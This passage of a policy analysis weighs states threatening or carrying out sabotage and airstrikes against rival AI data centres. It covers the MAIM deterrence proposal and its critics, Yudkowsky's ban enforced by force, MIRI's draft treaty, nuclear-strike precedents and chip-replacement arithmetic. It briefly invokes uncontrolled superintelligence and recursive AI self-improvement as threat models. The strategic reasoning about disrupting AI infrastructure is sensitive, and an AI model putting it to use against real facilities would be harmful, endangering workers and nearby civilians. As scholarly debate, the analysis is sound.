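Those two could also hurt markets without touching a trading system, by attacking the data centres of the American companies that, as RUSI noted, drive the US stock market. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the financing of AI is increasingly complex and circular, which makes it easier for trouble at one company to spread. But when investors changed their minds about AI companies' future profits several times in the second half of the year, the Bank found only limited effects on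 other markets. One damaged site would probably not cause a crisis unless it convinced investors that many more would follow.

North Korea has little stake in ordinary markets, but it needs the cryptocurrency market to keep working because the coins it steals are worth something only while other people will buy them. This gives it more reason to steal from exchanges than to destroy them. A collapse in prices would have reduced the value of the coins it stole from Binance.

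A short shock would gain any of these states very little, since prices recovered within half an hour in 2010 and within minutes in 2013. An attacker could make money by betting on the fall beforehand, but the bets would leave records with brokers. To do lasting harm, an attacker would have to keep payments stopped or ownership records corrupted for days. A state that wanted to limit the damage to itself would attack one country's banks rather than world markets, so a smaller economy with only a few cloud sites may be in more danger than New York.

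## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's superintelligence project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a founder of the data company Scale AI) set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They hope the prospect of sabotage will make states hold back, so that nobody has to carry out the threat. Most of their published critics agree that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, but doubt that threatening sabotage would prevent it.

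### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this rival's advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If the rival lost control, the AI would endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure other states much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use.

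They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. A country only a few months ahead when this began could end up far ahead.

The argument also requires AI projects to be easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier training happens in huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, that most developers have poor security, and that only a few suppliers make the best chips. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on staying ahead.

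If both claims are true, a state that tries to build superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which gives it a reason not to try. This applies to any pair of rivals. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors in TIME, asks readers to imagine Beijing on the verge of a recursion and consider how the United States might respond.

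Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM is already the default, because the great powers can spy on and damage each other's AI projects without a formal agreement. They also recommend preserving it. Either claim could be right without the other, because the first is about what states do and the second is about what they should do.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough probabilities on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

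Delaney's personal judgement is that there is a 42% chance that China carries out damaging attacks, made up of a 25% chance that the United States then backs down and a 17% chance that it refuses. Although he does not say so, even the 25% case is a failure of deterrence in the usual sense, which would have prevented the attack.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalating series of steps a state could take to stop a rival's project. It begins with espionage and proceeds through covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, to open cyber-attacks, physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list also includes assassinating researchers and using nuclear weapons, though he thinks the most extreme steps are by far the least likely.

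The lower steps of the escalation ladder give the rival a chance to stop before anyone is killed. They also let the attacker find out whether a mild method is enough. If both governments already know the ladder, a cyber-attack on a training cluster is less likely to look like the start of a general war.

MAIM's authors recommend several measures to keep this arrangement stable:

- Governments should discuss which AI projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond.
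- They should improve their ability to spy on and disable such projects.
- Companies should build large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- States should learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, eventually with the help of inspections.
- They should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic.

The last measure conflicts with the SL5 standard, which would make developers secure against the best state hackers. Delaney accepts that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose SL5, because it would make cyber-attacks harder and physical ones more likely. But a developer can't weaken its security only for responsible governments. Weak security would also help criminals steal the model, and a rival could use the same access to catch up.

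### Denial, punishment and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, giving an ally anti-tank missiles makes an invasion less likely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty beyond the failure of the act, such as economic sanctions that would leave an invader worse off even if the invasion succeeded. Strategists often consider denial more stable, because the threat is smaller and the defender has less to lose by carrying it out.

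MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which here means sabotaging a rival's AI project. But the top step of its escalation ladder is deterrence by punishment, which means threatening the rival's power grid or navy if it continues the project.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War arrangement in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAD deters attack by threatening punishment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Suppose the strike has a chance *π* of destroying the enemy's arsenal, attempting it causes the attacker a loss of *I*, and the enemy's retaliation causes a further loss of *D* if the strike fails. Striking first is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *I* is 10 and *D* is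 1,000, victory must be worth more than 1,020 when *π* is 50%, and more than 19,200 when *π* is 5%. Submarines and other hidden weapons keep *π* low, so both sides can safely wait.

A state that lost a race to superintelligence might have no way to retaliate afterwards, so it would have to act before its rival finished.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including unmistakable attacks, known attackers and retaliation that was almost certain to succeed, and conclude that MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping a project early and doesn't need retaliation. This is a good answer to the objection that a state might be unable to strike back. But a state that relies on early sabotage still has to recognise the danger, attack successfully and convince its rival beforehand that it will attack, and these requirements are also among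 Wildeford and Delaney's seven features.

### MIRI's seven conditions

In MIRI's critique of MAIM, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. He applies them mainly to the United States and China, with each trying to deter the other:

| Condition | MIRI's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful: small advances can add up to a dangerous one |
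| The deterring state can monitor the line | Doubtful: even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Weak: the original paper does not define the line precisely |
| It is able to carry out its threat | Weak: sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to do so | Uncertain: open attacks could escalate, though small ones might show resolve |
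| The threatened cost outweighs the likely gain | Weak: a delay is a small cost if the prize is world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain: leaders may avoid a risky project or may gamble out of fear |

MIRI concludes that states should draw the line much earlier, at something they can count, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This would be far more restrictive than MAIM, because it would stop the development of advanced AI well before anyone tried to automate research.

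### How reliable the sabotage would have to be

Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to the state that runs it, a sabotaged one loses the state 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. The project's expected value is 100(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 100/110, or about 0.91. In general, if a successful project is worth *V* and a sabotaged one loses *C*, the expected value is positive when *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *C*).

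| Value of success | Cost of a sabotaged attempt | Sabotage deters only if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 900 | 10% |

Denial works by raising *p*, and punishment by raising *C*. If the prize is as large as *Superintelligence Strategy* claims, denial has to be almost perfect. A state that can't achieve that could threaten a much greater cost, as in the last row, but a cost that large probably means war.

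For sabotage to succeed, the rival must notice the project in time, decide to attack, and do enough damage. If each step is 90% likely, *p* is only 73%. For *p* to reach 91%, each step would need to be about 97% likely.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Later success.** It treats a sabotaged project as a total loss. If the project would still have more than a 10% chance of winning afterwards, it would be worth starting even if sabotage were certain, because that chance is worth more than the 10 it costs.
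- **Fear of losing.** It gives holding back a value of zero. If a rival would otherwise certainly win, and losing would cost 100, success is in effect worth 200 and the threshold rises to 95%.
- **Loss of control.** It assumes that an undisturbed project goes well. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster costing 500, the project's value falls from 100 to 40 and the threshold to 80%. If the chance is 20%, the project isn't worth starting even without a threat of sabotage.
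- **Attitudes to risk.** A cautious government might give up a project with a small positive expected value, while a frightened one might gamble on a negative one.

The loss-of-control figures suggest that persuading a government that superintelligence is dangerous to itself could deter it more effectively than threatening its data centres.

Each state's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, assign a state 5 points if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other side does. If the chance that the rival holds back is *x*, holding back has an expected score of 5*x* and racing has one of 2*x* + 1, so holding back is better whenever *x* is more than a third. They stress that only the order of the scores matters, so the exact fraction means little. A threat of sabotage might still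 help if it convinced each side that the other was less likely to race.

### Vague red lines

Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI development may never produce an event that obvious. Wildeford and Delaney worry about salami slicing, in which a state advances by small steps, each too minor to justify a war.

Hendrycks's main candidate for a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. A developer could stay just short of that line by having AI systems design and run every experiment while a person approves each one, and removing that person might take an afternoon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that AI systems' large role in AI engineering may already be an early stage of the process. MIRI adds that a company can approach the line unintentionally, since a model trained to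 write better software will usually also be better at AI research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour.

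A vague threat can deter. But the grid example involves an attack that everyone would notice and that a country can easily choose not to make. AI companies move towards the proposed line by doing their normal work, and a government that wanted to avoid crossing it would have to restrict its most valuable industry without knowing how much restriction was enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This fits badly with their claim that MAIM works even if the victim can't identify the attacker. Engineers might mistake a covert attack for one of a cluster's everyday failures, so a government that wanted its sabotage to serve as a warning would have to admit responsibility. It would then risk the retaliation that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

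### Seeing a project in time

Even a clear line is useless if a state can't tell when its rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to expect mistakes. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and on using data efficiently. A breakthrough may happen too quickly for spies to report it in time. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, spying to judge a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so monitoring could itself increase tension.

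In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than American companies used for comparable work, so a count of its chips would have been a poor guide to what it could do.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one project in 50 is dangerous, and analysts flag 90% of the dangerous projects but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects, but if it waited for better evidence, it might miss a dangerous one.

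The time available for sabotage depends on how fast a recursion would be. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, while Abecassis worries that it could take days or weeks. If analysts need three months to confirm what is happening and leaders need another month to decide, a six-month recursion leaves two months for sabotage. A six-week recursion would be over before the analysts finish.

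Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve the information. Their first claim is true, since a frightened government might attack on bad evidence even without MAIM. But a doctrine of attacking suspicious projects could lead governments to act on evidence they would otherwise have set aside. It also gives them a reason to hide their projects, which makes everyone's information worse.

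MIRI points out that the proposed improvements are circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when sabotage is justified. The only way out MIRI sees is to threaten things other than dangerous AI projects, which the target would treat as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason and that mutual vulnerability would give them one. That could get negotiations started, because satellites can already find the largest sites. But until inspections began, neither side could reliably tell which sites were automating AI research.

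### Sabotage that only delays

Probably the most damaging objection to MAIM as a form of deterrence comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and so does a state that ignores the threat and is sabotaged. Since the two outcomes are about equally bad, a threatened state may as well continue its project.

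It has even more reason to try if sabotage wouldn't end the project. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has seen tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly and both slowed down, but he had not seen espionage, cyber-attacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players' choices are only weak evidence of what governments would do.

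Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The threat would encourage the rival to choose less dangerous methods and make it divert money from research to protection. If it refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, other states would also learn that it was hostile.

This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a rival down. A six-month delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer or governments used it to reach an agreement. But this case doesn't answer the RAND objection, because a rival that continues under attack has not been deterred. The reply works better when the saboteur threatens to attack only if the rival uses one dangerous method. A developer that could keep its data centres by leaving people in charge of AI research would risk losing them if it automated that research fully.

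Delaying a rival's project may also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train dangerous models without huge data centres. If the computing power needed for a given model fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needed 90 large sites today would need ten in two years. They conclude that such deterrence could only be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, since they hope MAIM will hold for some years while states build something more reliable.

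The rival's defences could improve in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a well-protected project might use many AI systems to find and fix its security flaws, and if covert sabotage and cyber-attacks then stopped working, only missiles would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja count a rival's spending on protection as a benefit of MAIM, but that spending could remove the safer steps of the escalation ladder.

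### Attacking a nuclear power

The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Fewer strikes could still do a lot of damage, but they would start a war and might not stop the project.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Their main counter-example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

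The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for MAIM, because the Soviet Union backed down. But American aircraft had photographed the missiles, and everyone knew what they could do. A government that wanted to attack a data centre would have to persuade its generals, allies and public that the data centre was about to become a comparable threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes will change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on foreign computer systems. Their reply is convincing for espionage and covert sabotage, which states already use against each other, but much less so for missile strikes. Their closest analogy for MAIM is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

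Their own example of a successful vague threat also counts against their argument. If the possibility of nuclear retaliation has discouraged cyber-attacks on the American power grid, it would probably discourage serious ones on American data centres too. Wildeford and Delaney make this point about China, whose leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Delaney notes that the United States could strengthen this effect by publicly promising severe retaliation. Each side would then be trying to deter the other, and the one with more to lose from a war would be under more pressure to give way.

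A desperate state might accept the risk anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. This makes an attack on a nuclear power more believable, but it also weakens the case that deterrence would be stable.

### Whether the threat would provoke a war

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They say a bid for sole control of superintelligence could count as an act of war.

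That may be a fair moral argument, but it does little to reduce the danger, because both sides would probably believe it about themselves. An American government would see its companies as doing lawful business and Chinese sabotage as aggression, while China would see its sabotage as self-defence, and the two could end up at war even if both were sincere.

MAIM could also give each side a reason to hurry, and Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to prevent the attack. If a government believed this, it would want to finish quickly and in secret, and its rival would want to attack early. In a crisis, each could decide to strike first simply because it expected the other to do so.

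Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these pressures come from superintelligence itself. They argue that states racing without MAIM would have the same fears, but no agreed escalation ladder, discussion of red lines or inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing and have some sympathy for deterrence, say they can't determine whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and nobody else has settled the question. Hendrycks and Khoja have shown that criticising MAIM is not enough to show that a race would be safer, but they haven't shown that MAIM is safer than a policy of reassurance and resilience, such as the one in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

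The case for threatening sabotage depends heavily on whether superintelligence would bring sudden dominance. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Mazarr expects AI to improve through many small steps, and much faster in some fields than in others. A state that fell behind would then have time to respond and might never have to choose between attacking and submitting.

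If they are right, MAIM would have states risk war over a danger that might not arrive in that form. If a recursion did produce a sudden leap, states would have a much stronger motive for sabotage but less time to carry it out. MAIM works best if AI advances fast enough to alarm a rival but slowly enough for the rival to react. Delaney thinks an advance over months to years would be about right.

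Another reason for caution is that an American threat to sabotage Chinese projects could help persuade Chinese leaders that they are in a race to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

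### The strikes of 2026 as evidence

The 2026 strikes bear on some of MAIM's premises, but they did not test it directly because no nuclear power attacked another's frontier AI project that year.

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in April 2025 that governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". Within 18 months, Iran, Russia, Ukraine and reportedly the United States had all attacked data centres. In April 2026, Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* described civilian technology as one of the war's most vulnerable targets. Hendrycks and Khoja were right that norms could change quickly. But these states were already at war, and they mostly wanted to disrupt or punish an enemy. Bombing a data centre in peacetime because of what a model might become would be a much bigger step.

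Ukraine's attacks on Yandex are the closest case, because a state without nuclear weapons hit a nuclear power's main AI supercomputing sites. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Having nuclear weapons therefore doesn't prevent attacks on a state's data centres, at least when the attacker is already fighting for its survival and the target's AI is years behind the leaders'.

The UAE's response to Iran is more useful evidence about how people react to threats. Iran's attacks and threats have reportedly led the UAE to consider dispersing and protecting its Stargate campus, but not to abandon it, as critics of MAIM would predict. The comparison is imperfect because a deterrent threat needs a promise of restraint, and Iran never offered to leave the campus alone if the UAE stopped building AI.

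Punishment didn't work well either, since Russia kept attacking Ukrainian data centres after Ukraine retaliated. Russia may have expected Ukraine to keep attacking even if Russia stopped, and so had little to gain from stopping. China or the United States would likewise have little reason to slow down its AI projects if it expected its rival to sabotage them anyway.

There is almost no public evidence about covert sabotage, the part of the escalation ladder that states would be most likely to use. MIRI asked in 2025 why nobody had yet seen the United States or China try to stop the other's AI progress by means stronger than export controls. They may not have tried, or one of them may have passed off an attack as an ordinary hardware fault.

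## Destroying data centres to enforce a ban on dangerous AI

Under MAIM, each state threatens its rivals' AI projects and carries on with its own. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a worldwide ban in 2023 on training more powerful models. Governments would also apply the ban to themselves, and would enforce it by destroying a data centre if nothing else worked. Such a strike makes sense only if the danger is great enough, the participating governments can detect violations, bombing would stop the work, and the fighting would stay limited.

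### What Yudkowsky proposed

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would agree to shut down their large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

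The target could therefore be a country that had not signed any agreement. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader objected that states had sometimes used force against nuclear proliferation but had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky describes a conventional missile strike by a state after diplomacy has failed. He rejects critics' frequent descriptions of the plan as a call to bomb data centres in general, or even to use nuclear weapons on them. A reader quoted in the comments an earlier, unscripted remark by Yudkowsky about a treaty enforced with nuclear weapons, but he appears to have withdrawn that remark.

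Yudkowsky opposes private violence. In the same comments, he discusses a recent firebomb attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that attacking one company or researcher achieves nothing, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would make the discoveries. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would delay the disaster slightly without reducing the number of deaths.

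The same reasoning applies to a state that bombs one data centre while the rest of the world carries on developing AI. By Yudkowsky's argument, a strike can help only once a ban covers nearly all the chips.

### The draft treaty and the steps before force

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), governments would inspect every large collection of GPUs and ban research that makes training more efficient. Member states would bomb a rogue state's data centres as a last resort, even if that state threatened nuclear war. Alexander considers this the usual approach to arms control, which requires at least a believable threat of force. He is more doubtful that the major powers would ever agree to the ban.

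MIRI published a full draft treaty that November. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. A dispute between members could go through these steps:

1. A member that suspects a violation notifies the other country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain.
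2. The Executive Council can order an inspection at short notice, and the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. Members try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. A member may then sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

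A state that uses force must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not take territory or overthrow the government. The Council reviews the attack afterwards. *Article XII*, an earlier version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the Council to report to a conference of all the members, but the later draft leaves this out.

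These rules restrain a government less than they seem to. The treaty lets any member attack without the Council's approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes force as acceptable only in emergencies or after a state has exhausted the alternatives. A government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence would almost certainly call it an emergency and skip the first four steps.

### How great the danger would have to be

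Suppose a project has a probability *p* of causing human extinction, and a strike has a chance *s* of preventing that. The strike also has a chance *w* of starting a nuclear war that would do a fraction *h* as much harm as extinction. By this measure, the strike is worthwhile only if *ps* is greater than *wh*. If *s* is 20%, *w* is 5% and *h* is a half, then *wh* is 2.5%. Someone who puts *p* at 95% gets 19% for *ps* and favours the strike, while someone who puts *p* at 10% gets 2% and opposes it.

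People who have thought about the question for years give very different estimates. Alexander believes that MIRI's is around 95% to 99%, while his own is below 25%. There are no past cases from which to calculate the figure.

The best reason for caution is that people have been sure of coming disasters before. Alexander recalls that fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the disaster never came. He still thinks AI deserves more concern than most speculative risks, because people would have to act before a superintelligence existed. Scher and colleagues argue that no government would let a nuclear power station run with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their comparison is a good argument for a ban but a weaker one for a strike, because a strike could itself cause a catastrophe.

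Breaking the ban would also be much less dangerous than building superintelligence. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times that. A country could violate the treaty by repeating a run that had already proved harmless. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. It also gives sanctions time to work before anyone has to consider a strike, but it would make a strike over a small violation very hard to justify.

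### Whether members would notice a violation

The draft requires members to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. They would look for hidden chips by tracking sales and electricity use, protecting whistleblowers and spying on each other. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that AI projects are probably easy to see as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

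A smaller violation would be easier to hide. If an H100 does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which would be easy to conceal in a large factory. Members would probably detect a project on the scale of Colossus 2, but they could miss many smaller ones that broke the rules.

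Intelligence agencies can miss many of a country's nuclear sites, as they did in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The US Air Force's official study of the war found that American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began. Inspectors who entered the country after the war found more than 20.

The draft relies on inspectors too, but the Executive Council has to approve their visits unanimously. With only the United States and China on the Council, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its spies. Scher and colleagues also expect people inside a secret project to report it out of fear for their own lives. That is plausible for a project with thousands of staff, but less so for one with a few dozen loyal engineers.

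### What attacks did to nuclear programmes

In June 1981, Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The attack is the most famous precedent for bombing a dangerous project, and its defenders argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq to use a slower method of making bomb material, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, had argued in 2005 that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material.

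Iraq's nuclear weapons programme ended because the country lost the 1991 war and had to let inspectors dismantle what they found. Bombing alone had not ended the programme, and had given Iraq a reason to hide its work.

Syria is a better example for supporters of strikes. Israel destroyed a reactor there in September 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor, as far as anyone knows, rebuilt it. Syria had depended on North Korean help, so it could not easily start again. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which let Syria's government avoid a humiliating admission. But the civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to know whether Syria would have tried again.

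Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably destroyed about 1,000 enrichment centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. Ivanka Barzashka, who studied the plant's output, argued in 2013 that the worm had little effect on enrichment and may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its equipment.

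In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. Early American estimates of how far this set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, but has never let the agency inspect it.

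The strikes made it much harder to see what remained. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by 19 November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (The National, 2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It has also raised the possibility of enriching uranium to 90%, the level usually used in weapons, according to *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R).

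Attacks have therefore delayed nuclear programmes, but in Iraq and Iran the attacks also made it harder for outsiders to see what was left. A treaty that depends on inspection could face the same problem, since a country that expected to be bombed would have good reason to stop declaring its chips.

### How soon a country could replace its chips

Iran could build its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced AI chips. The lasting effect of a strike therefore depends on whether the targeted country can buy replacement chips.

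Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing by about 26% a quarter. At that rate, if sales in the latest quarter were 1, they were 0.79 in the quarter before and 0.63 in the quarter before that. Adding up all the quarters gives a total of about 4.8, so all the AI chips ever sold have less than five times the computing power of those sold in the latest quarter. The true figure is probably a little lower, because sales grew even faster before 2024.

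A country that lost half its chips would need to buy 2.4 times as many as it now buys in a quarter to replace them. If it kept its usual share of new sales, it would buy 1.26 times its current quarterly amount in the next quarter and 1.59 times that amount in the one after, for a total of 2.85 times. It would therefore replace the lost chips within two quarters, as long as it had buildings and power ready.

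More generally, if a country loses a fraction *f* of its chips and can still buy a fraction *r* of its usual share of new ones, it needs 9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *f*/*r*) months to return to its old level:

| Chips lost | Keeps its usual share of sales | Gets half of that | Gets a tenth of that | Completely cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 9 months | 23 months | Never |
| 90% | 8 months | 13 months | 30 months | Never |

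Even then it would be behind, because its rivals would have been buying chips too. Nine months after losing half its stock, a country would have 25% less than it would otherwise have had, and after 18 months it would have 12.5% less.

These times are too short if the attack also destroys buildings and substations, which can take longer to replace than the chips.

The table suggests that an embargo matters more than the size of the strike. Destroying 90% of the chips instead of 50% adds only three months if the country can keep buying, while cutting its purchases to a tenth adds a year and a half after the smaller strike. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. A strike would therefore be much more effective under a ban than in an open race, as long as smugglers could not get around the embargo. An embargo would work less well against China, which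 has begun to make its own AI chips.

The draft lets members keep their existing chips for approved uses, which shortens the time a country would need to break out of the ban. Scher and colleagues accept that if everyone destroyed their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the benefits of today's AI and rely on monitoring, possibly with limits on new chip production.

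### Scattered chips and better algorithms

A country that expected an attack could spread its chips over many sites. Suppose it had 20 equal sites, and the attackers had an 80% chance of finding and destroying each one. They would destroy all 20 only about 1% of the time, and on average four would survive. Training could continue on those four, but it would take at least five times as long, and longer still if slow connections between the sites held up the work.

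Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a project needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country that lost 90% of its chips and could buy no more would make up for the loss in about two years.

The same trend could eventually make the smallest clusters dangerous. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. After two years of improvements in algorithms, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about seven months. A sudden discovery could make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

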